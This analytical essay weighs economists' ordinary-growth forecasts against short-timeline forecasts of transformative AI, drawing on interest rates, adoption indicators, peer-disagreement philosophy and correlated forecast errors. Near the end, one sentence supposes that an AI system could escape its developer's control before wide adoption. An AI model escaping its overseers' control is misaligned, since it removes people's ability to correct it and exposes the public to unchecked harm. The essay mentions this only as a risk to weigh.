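Public remarks by senior officials are mixed evidence. In October 2026 the CBO's director called it "probably not plausible" that a strong economy alone could steady US debt, which would take growth of 5 to 6 percent (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). This suggests that the director really doubts fast growth. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett forecast 5 percent growth in 2027 (Chinn, 2026, *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast*), while AEI puts the administration's expectation at 3 percent a year. An official's stated view can evidently differ from the published one. But Hassett is a political appointee with an obvious reason to sound optimistic, so his remark is a poor guide to what career forecasters think.

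Comparing the forecasts of staff who know a lot about AI with those of their colleagues would test whether ignorance of AI keeps the forecasts low. But people who expect AI to matter are more likely to study it, so their higher forecasts might be the cause of their knowledge rather than the result. Following the same people over time would be a better test. This could be done with Federal Reserve officials, who will make projections before and after receiving the findings of the Fed's task force on productivity and jobs. Karger and colleagues' sample, which includes both economists who study AI and economists who study growth, would allow a quicker but weaker comparison.

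### Interest rates as a check

Investors aren't bound by the institutions' publishing rules, and they lose money when they are wrong, so interest rates are a partly independent check. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that an expectation of transformative AI should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, as do people who expect AI to kill them, so borrowers have to offer savers more. Barhoumi and colleagues repeat this argument in their April 2026 IMF note but see only limited evidence in real rates that markets expect extremely rapid growth soon. Rates are still ordinary. In late October the Federal Reserve kept its policy rate at 3.75–4 percent, a little under 2 percent in real terms if inflation returns to the 2 percent target. The main objection is that most investors may never have considered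 the question, and the few who have can't easily move the market. They might have to hold a losing bet for years, and their winnings would be worth little if AI had made everyone rich or killed everyone.

A rough calculation shows how much the test could detect. Suppose each extra point of expected growth raises the real rate by one point, and that growth would jump from 2 to 15 percent in 2032. Average growth over the ten years from 2027 would then be 8.5 percent instead of 2. Investors who gave this a 40 percent chance would want about 2.6 points more on a ten-year bond, and those who gave it a 10 percent chance would want about 0.65 points more. (Allowing for risk lowers these to about 2.1 and 0.5 points.)

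An extra two percentage points on interest rates would be hard to miss, so bond investors as a group probably don't share short-timeline forecasters' expectations. An extra half point could easily be hidden by other influences. Between the Federal Reserve's July and September meetings, yields on Treasury bonds of two to ten years rose by about 0.35 points. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) mention several causes, including strong economic data, expectations of a higher policy rate, geopolitics and heavy borrowing to build AI infrastructure. That borrowing can raise rates even if nobody expects AI to transform growth, because it competes with other borrowing for the same savings.

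Share prices don't help much more. According to the same minutes, higher profits and profit forecasts accounted for all of this year's rise in share prices, while investors paid less for each dollar of earnings than before, which doesn't look like a rush to buy into explosive growth. But expectations of such growth should also raise interest rates, which reduces what future profits are worth today, so share prices could rise or fall.

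Higher interest rates would show what people believe, but not whether they are right. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) uses a model in which households and firms receive news that productivity will jump in a year. They immediately spend more, inflation rises, and the central bank raises rates. For the first three quarters, the economy behaves the same way whether the news is true or false.

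If interest rates stay low, that is some evidence of informed disbelief, because it shows that people outside the institutions also doubt explosive growth. This evidence is not fully independent, because bond investors read the IMF's and the Federal Reserve's forecasts and base their pricing models on the same history of 2 percent growth.

### Testing the sceptics' assumptions

In a May 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Shenk traced the range of growth estimates to three assumptions, each of which already implies predictions we can check.

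The first observation concerns which work AI can do. Acemoglu thinks AI will mostly be confined to tasks with clear measures of success, while Korinek expects it to keep moving up to harder ones. Shenk suggests watching wages. If copywriters earn less while nurses, teachers and tradespeople don't, Acemoglu is right. If wage gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain, AI is reaching the harder work. The difference matters because copywriters make up only about 0.17 percent of the US workforce, while nurses and other health workers make up about 13 percent.

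The second assumption is about whether institutions can absorb AI. The trend in adoption matters more than its level, especially in regulated industries such as health care. AI may read scans better than most radiologists, but a hospital also needs device approval, insurance codes and a rule for who pays when the system misses a tumour. If hospitals adopt AI quickly despite these obstacles, health care will no longer be the best example of slow diffusion.

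The third is about whether AI can automate discovery. Shenk proposes looking for more patents per dollar of research spending, a shorter time to a first patent, and higher success rates in clinical trials. The most important sign would be research output that grows with spending on computing power rather than the number of researchers.

In May, Shenk judged that sceptics were "winning on points." AI use was below 10 percent in most sectors, wage gaps were not narrowing, and measures of scientific productivity showed no upturn. Mathematics has since become an exception, because the problem that AI solved in September is a clear case of machine discovery. But mathematicians don't need patients, laboratories or regulators, so theirs was probably the easiest science to automate. The result is therefore better evidence about Shenk's third assumption than about the second.

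These indicators test whether the sceptics are right, but telling disbelief from convention also requires watching how forecasters respond to the results. If hospitals adopt AI three times as fast as economists expected, an economist whose low forecast depended on slow adoption should raise it or find another reason for it. If institutions keep the same forecast through several such surprises and never discuss them, it is hard to believe that the forecast depended on the reasons they gave.

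### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A feedback loop should appear first in AI research, where the evidence conflicts. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, although its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

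On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

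The two findings are compatible because they concern different companies and measure different things. Google DeepMind addressed the cause of its progress, but it was assessing itself. METR's analysis shows that one measure of progress at OpenAI accelerated, but not that AI was the cause. More computing power, better data or a good idea from a human researcher could have the same effect. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that research goes seven times faster.

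Google DeepMind's account may also be out of date. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The reports make some speed-up more likely than it seemed in October, but they give no good estimate of its size. Better evidence would be progress that stays above trend at several companies while their computing power and research staff grow at the usual rate.

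A confirmed speed-up would be strong evidence against forecasts that assume AI will stay about as good as it is. It would be much weaker evidence against the views of economists such as Moll and Imas, who already accept an explosion in capabilities and expect slow adoption and bottlenecks to limit its effect on growth.

### Why slow growth in 2027 would settle little

US growth of about 2 percent in 2027 should barely change the probability that transformative AI is near, though many people would take it as a victory for the institutions. Most short-timeline forecasters expect the economy to take off later than that, so slow growth in 2027 is almost as likely if transformative AI is near as if it isn't. It would be strong evidence only against forecasts like Musk's, which predicted double-digit growth by then.

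Slow growth would be even less useful for telling the two readings apart, because an economist who studied AI closely and expected little growth from it would have been right, and so would one who copied last year's forecast.

A moderate rise in growth would also be hard to interpret, as current productivity figures show. US output per hour grew by 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 and by 2.4 percent a year since 2022, according to the CSIS report that Huxiu summarises. But TFP, adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and machines, grew by only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026. CSIS attributes the faster growth in output per hour to firms that kept spare workers during the pandemic and later let them go. It found no significant link with any of six measures of AI use. In October, Warsh called productivity growth in the same economy strong.

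The output data can also change. Warsh said in the same statement that estimated growth in the first half of 2026 had been revised up from 1.8 percent to 2.4 percent. That 0.6-point revision is larger than most of the institutions' estimates of what AI will add to annual growth.

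## How much weight short-timeline forecasters should give these forecasts

Growth in 2027 is unlikely to settle the argument, so short-timeline forecasters have to decide now how far to move towards economists who expect ordinary growth. The published forecasts should move them very little, because institutions would probably forecast ordinary growth whether or not transformative AI was near. The economists' own views are harder to dismiss, since many have considered very capable AI and given reasons for their doubts. Deciding how far to move towards those views is a case of what philosophers call the problem of peer disagreement, in which equally capable people with much the same evidence reach different conclusions.

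### Deferring to economists

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) argues for moving almost all the way to the expert consensus. On this view, people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally reliable person, and much less than an expert's. Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their evidence. Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60 percent, and over thousands of such trees would be more accurate than someone who always sided with Adam. Adam has no better reason than the outsider to favour his own estimate, and he can't appeal to the shape of the leaves, because his 80 percent already takes that into account.

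The philosophers David Christensen and Adam Elga defend similar "conciliatory" views. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident, even the one who is right. Elga adds that how much weight to give another person's opinion should depend on how reliable you thought they were before the disagreement. On "steadfast" views, by contrast, people who have reasoned well may keep their beliefs. Lewis admits that most epistemologists don't hold conciliatory views, which is awkward for a view on which people should defer to experts. Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, argues only that modesty is permissible in groups such as juries.

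Lewis has a useful question for anyone who wants to dismiss the experts: "How are you better?" Economists have a poor record of predicting changes in growth, but short-timeline forecasters don't have a better one. Economists' training may bias them, but spending years among people who expect powerful AI soon may also bias a forecaster. Flaws like these reduce the experts' advantage, but they don't show that the critics forecast better.

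The main difficulty with Lewis's approach is choosing the experts. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful are coming. Experts on explosives would have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Questions about AI and growth have the same problem, because economists and AI researchers both have a claim to be the relevant experts.

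Lewis suggests checking whether members of one group come to agree with the other after talking to them. Economists who have worked closely on AI have moved much closer to short-timeline forecasters' views on capabilities, but less so on growth. Charles Jones, Moll and Imas all accept that AI is improving very rapidly but expect growth to stay well below 10 percent, while Korinek is more open to very fast growth. This group is small and self-selected, but its views give short-timeline forecasters more reason to defer to economists on growth than on AI capabilities.

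### Deferring very little

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky argued that predictions of transformative AI didn't contradict any expert consensus, because no field of experts studied the question. The relevant knowledge was spread across AI, neuroscience, probability, growth economics and history. Karnofsky compared the task to forecasting an election, which is a different skill from academic political science. If economists had never examined the question, their failure to predict a transformation would be weak evidence against one. Karnofsky also warned that people who always wait for a robust consensus will never notice anything important early.

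Karnofsky rejected the demand for a consensus without adopting very short timelines. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside critique, found these probabilities reasonable given the technical reports behind them, and concluded that credible experts had reviewed all but two of those reports.

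The claim that nobody has studied the question is much weaker now. Economists have since built models of explosive growth, attended workshops and spent about eight hours each on Karger and colleagues' survey. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky was helping to run in 2021, paid for that survey. The field is young and its members disagree, but a forecaster can no longer dismiss economists as a group for not having studied the question. Karnofsky also agreed with sceptics that discussion of these ideas was small, homogeneous and insular, which is a reason to be cautious about agreement among short-timeline forecasters as well.

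Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, makes the stronger claim that training in economics can make people worse at thinking about future AI. Byrnes argues that AI that could do everything an ambitious person does would have no stable market price, and that its production would grow explosively. In the long run, a larger workforce doesn't run out of useful work, because there are always new companies to found and new things to do. Producing more of a good also tends to make it cheaper as firms gain experience. Both would be true of this AI, so producing more of it would make it cheaper, and there would always be more work for it. Economists who think of machines as "capital", which people use to do their work, may never consider this possibility.

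A commenter more favourable to economics replied that a market can be in equilibrium at every moment while supply, demand and prices change, and that shortages of chips or electricity could slow the feedback. The commenter thought economists and people like Byrnes disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Byrnes answered that economists who treat such AI as obviously far off are taking sides between AI experts on a technical question outside economics.

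That is a good answer to an economist who predicts low growth because AI will stall. It is a weaker answer to the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, who forecast modest growth even when told to assume very capable AI. Byrnes could reply that they imagined weaker AI than they were told to assume. But Jones, Moll and Imas are unlikely to have overlooked the possibility of very capable AI. A theory of why economists make mistakes is useful for checking their arguments, but their arguments about bottlenecks and adoption still need an answer.

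### The AI insiders' own biases

Someone who stops deferring to economists may start deferring to AI insiders without noticing. Karnofsky opposed relying on AI researchers alone and compared it to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers know part of the answer, but building a technology is different from forecasting its effects.

Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies making the largest investments in AI often make the most aggressive forecasts too. The forecasts help justify the investment, and outsiders then cite the investment as evidence for the forecasts. A company may also spend heavily because it fears that a competitor will get there first, even if it thinks powerful AI is only a possibility. (This doesn't make the spending uninformative. People who risk billions of dollars usually believe there is some chance of a return.)

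Selection may bias forecasts as much as financial incentives do. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it or make a career of forecasting it, so a survey of either group would find optimism even if nobody had an incentive to exaggerate. Selection also affects economists, since those who find talk of explosive growth absurd are unlikely to specialise in it.

Insiders also disagree with each other. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion that shares Karnofsky's title, three specialists estimated when AI would be able to do 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Ege Erdil's was 40. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work as 2045, whereas Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything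 in 2026 or 2027. Deferring to insiders therefore means choosing between them, and a forecaster who chooses Amodei over Erdil is mostly relying on their own judgement.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace much of this disagreement to non-technical assumptions about history, such as whether technological progress as a whole keeps accelerating when individual technologies level off. They want more kinds of people to count as experts. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Knowing some economic history, unlike knowing how language models work, might have helped someone find the flaw in that forecast.

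### Why nine forecasts count as about one

Lewis's case for deference depends partly on the number of guesses being averaged. If individual errors are independent, averaging ten guesses reduces the typical error to about a third of that of a single guess, and averaging a hundred reduces it to a tenth. Averaging helps much less when forecasts share their errors.

Suppose *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ (rho), where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average is then only as accurate as this number of independent forecasts:

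effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

This follows from the variance of an average of *n* forecasts, which is the variance of one forecast multiplied by (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*. If the errors were independent, it would be the variance of one forecast divided by *n*. The table applies the formula to nine forecasts, the number of US growth forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared.

| Correlation between errors | Nine forecasts are worth | The most that any number could be worth |
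|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, nine forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding a hundred more institutions would hardly help. The true correlation for errors about AI is unknown, but 0.8 isn't extreme, since the errors of private forecasters and the IMF have had a correlation above 0.9. Part of that correlation comes from shocks nobody could have predicted, so it doesn't mean the forecasters copied each other, but averaging can't remove a shared error whatever its cause.

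One reason forecasts share blind spots is that they use similar models. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that standard forecasts of AI's economic impact, such as Acemoglu's, add up its effects on individual tasks. It argues that they all miss AI's gradual effect on what people collectively know. That effect could make growth lower than forecast, so a shared blind spot isn't always a reason to expect faster growth.

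Some estimates are also inputs to others. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) includes a cautious scenario in which AI raises TFP by 0.265 percent over a decade, a figure obtained by halving Acemoglu's central estimate. Treating it as a second, independent low estimate would count Acemoglu's twice. Forecasters also all start from the same national accounts and the same history of roughly 2 percent growth.

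The last cause is that forecasters look at each other's numbers. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, where each person combined their own observation with the average guess so far. The more they deferred to the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. In a version with nine people who each give 80 percent weight to the average so far, the first person's observation gets 69 percent of the weight in the final average, instead of 11 percent. The nine guesses appear to agree closely, but they are worth only about two independent ones.

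Lewis recognises this problem and recommends keeping two numbers: what a person would believe from their own analysis alone, and what they believe after taking other people's views into account. Publishing the first is better because others can then combine independent views. Institutions that stay close to the consensus are in effect publishing the second.

Correlated errors can greatly reduce how much a forecaster should defer to a group. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives double-digit growth a 40 percent chance and nine equally reliable economists each give it 5 percent. Counting everyone equally gives 8.5 percent. If the economists' errors have a correlation of 0.8, together they count as about 1.2 people, and the result is 21 percent. Adding eight friends of the forecaster who also say 40 percent barely changes this, because people who read the same essays and extrapolate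 the same trends have correlated errors too. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.8, the two groups count equally and the result is 22.5 percent.

### Weighting by question

A prediction of fast growth requires very capable AI, wide use and a jump in output, so giving economists a single weight is too crude. Lewis suggests a version of modesty that fits this case, in which people use their own judgement to work out how the parts of a question fit together and defer to experts on each part. Lewis's example is astronomers who once dismissed space travel. They agreed with early rocket scientists about the acceleration a rocket would need, but had no expertise on whether anyone could build such a rocket.

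Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 percent chance of very capable AI by 2030, a 40 percent chance of wide use soon after if it arrives, and a 40 percent chance of double-digit growth if both happen. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 9.6 percent. If the forecaster defers to economists on the last two and lowers them to 25 and 20 percent, the chance of all three falls to 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 3 percent, but the forecaster's chance of very capable AI by 2030 is still 60 percent.

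| Whose view the forecaster adopts | Very capable AI | Wide use | Double-digit growth | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own throughout | 60 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent | 9.6 percent |
| Economists' on use and growth | 60 percent | 25 percent | 20 percent | 3.0 percent |
| Halfway to economists' on use and growth | 60 percent | 32.5 percent | 30 percent | 5.9 percent |
| Halfway to economists' throughout | 37 percent | 32.5 percent | 30 percent | 3.6 percent |
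| Economists' throughout | 14 percent | 25 percent | 20 percent | 0.7 percent |

The 14 percent is the average probability that economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave the rapid scenario. The 25 and 20 percent are illustrative, but their product, 5 percent, matches the chance those economists gave to growth above 10 percent in the late 2040s if AI progress was rapid. That 5 percent could be too high or too low for the early 2030s, which the survey did not cover. The survey's AI experts put that chance at 10.4 percent, and with their figure the forecaster's total would be 6.2 percent.

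Economists know some useful things about AI progress, so their forecasts are a reason to adjust the 60 percent. They study whether companies can keep financing ever larger data centres, how quickly the supply of chips and electricity can grow, and whether research gets harder as a field advances, all of which affect how soon very capable AI arrives. Economists have also done some of the best work on whether automated research would speed itself up.

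A more serious problem is that the survey's AI experts gave the rapid scenario only 16 percent. The middle half of responses ranged from 7 to 20 percent among economists and from 5 to 20 percent among AI experts. So a forecaster who keeps 60 percent isn't deferring to AI experts in general. If they adopted the AI experts' 16 percent and kept their own views on use and growth, their total would fall to 2.6 percent, lower than if they instead deferred to economists on both.

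Short-timeline forecasters have better reasons for keeping a high probability. The survey ended in February 2026, before AI solved several famous open problems, and people with short timelines have predicted AI progress better than most. The rapid scenario also requires robots that outperform people in homes and factories, so someone who defines transformative AI by mental work alone can reasonably give it a higher probability. But they must then use that definition throughout, and AI that can't do physical work is less likely to cause double-digit growth. A forecaster who expects AI well beyond the rapid scenario, however, has less reason to adopt the 5 percent given by the economists, who were asked about weaker AI.

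AI researchers also know something about use and growth. They see which tasks customers give to AI, and they may know sooner than economists whether a supposed bottleneck is about to disappear. If AI could learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems, the history of electrification would be a poor guide to its adoption, and AI researchers are well placed to judge how close AI is to doing this.

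Their impressions of how useful AI is can be badly wrong, though. In a randomised trial by METR that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The trial dates from 2025 and the tools have improved enormously since, so it is a poor guide to how useful AI is now. But it shows why an insider's sense that AI has transformed their own work is weak evidence about productivity elsewhere.

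Economists and AI experts may disagree less about adoption than the example assumes. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects AI to assist with 62 percent of US work hours by 2050, and the median AI expert expects 60 percent. An hour counts as assisted whether AI does a little of the work or nearly all of it, so the two groups could still disagree somewhat about adoption. But the AI experts forecast considerably faster economic growth, so the groups seem to differ more over how much output AI adds once people are using it. Economists' expertise is most relevant to that question, so a short-timeline forecaster should defer to them most there. How much to defer on adoption is less clear, but moving about halfway towards the economists' view seems reasonable.

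### When the answer depends on GDP

People who define transformative AI by its effect on growth need all three steps to happen, so they can't disregard the economists. To think double-digit growth more likely than not, someone would need to give each step a probability of about 80 percent, for a combined probability of 51 percent. Adopting the economists' numbers for use and growth would lower this to 4 percent, and moving halfway toward them would lower it to 21 percent. All of these numbers would be lower for a threshold of 30 percent growth. Anyone who confidently forecasts explosive growth by the early 2030s therefore needs a specific reason to think that economists are wrong about adoption and bottlenecks, which better evidence of AI progress can't provide alone.

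For someone concerned with capability itself, the relevant number in the original example is 60 percent, and deferring to economists on growth doesn't change it. Byrnes argues that the world could change beyond recognition without especially high GDP growth, for example if the new technology is cheap and regulation keeps other sectors expensive. Some of the most serious risks also don't require wide use. An AI system could escape its developer's control, or help someone build a weapon, before most firms had adopted it. Sarma and colleagues note that capabilities could increase rapidly inside AI laboratories before much economic deployment.

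Other risks do depend on adoption. Mass unemployment requires firms to replace workers, and a gradual loss of human control over institutions requires those institutions to hand decisions to AI. The relevant probability for these risks is 24 percent on the forecaster's own numbers and 15 percent if the forecaster defers to economists about adoption, and neither figure requires a growth forecast.

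Economic growth can still matter indirectly to people who care only about capability. Companies need revenue or willing investors to pay for larger models, and several years of disappointing economic results could cut off that funding. That would be a reason to lower the 60 percent somewhat, particularly for dates after 2030. Estimating by how much would require a forecast of AI companies' revenue, which can grow very quickly while GDP grows at 2 percent.

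The probability also doesn't determine what someone should work on. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* gives full automation of AI research a 50 percent chance within five years and says deferring to other experts doesn't lengthen that timeline much. But the commenter's first reason for focusing on short timelines is that work aimed at them has more leverage, because fewer people are doing it and less will have changed before it matters. Someone who accepts that argument could give other experts' forecasts much more weight and still prepare for short timelines, just as governments plan for wars they think unlikely.
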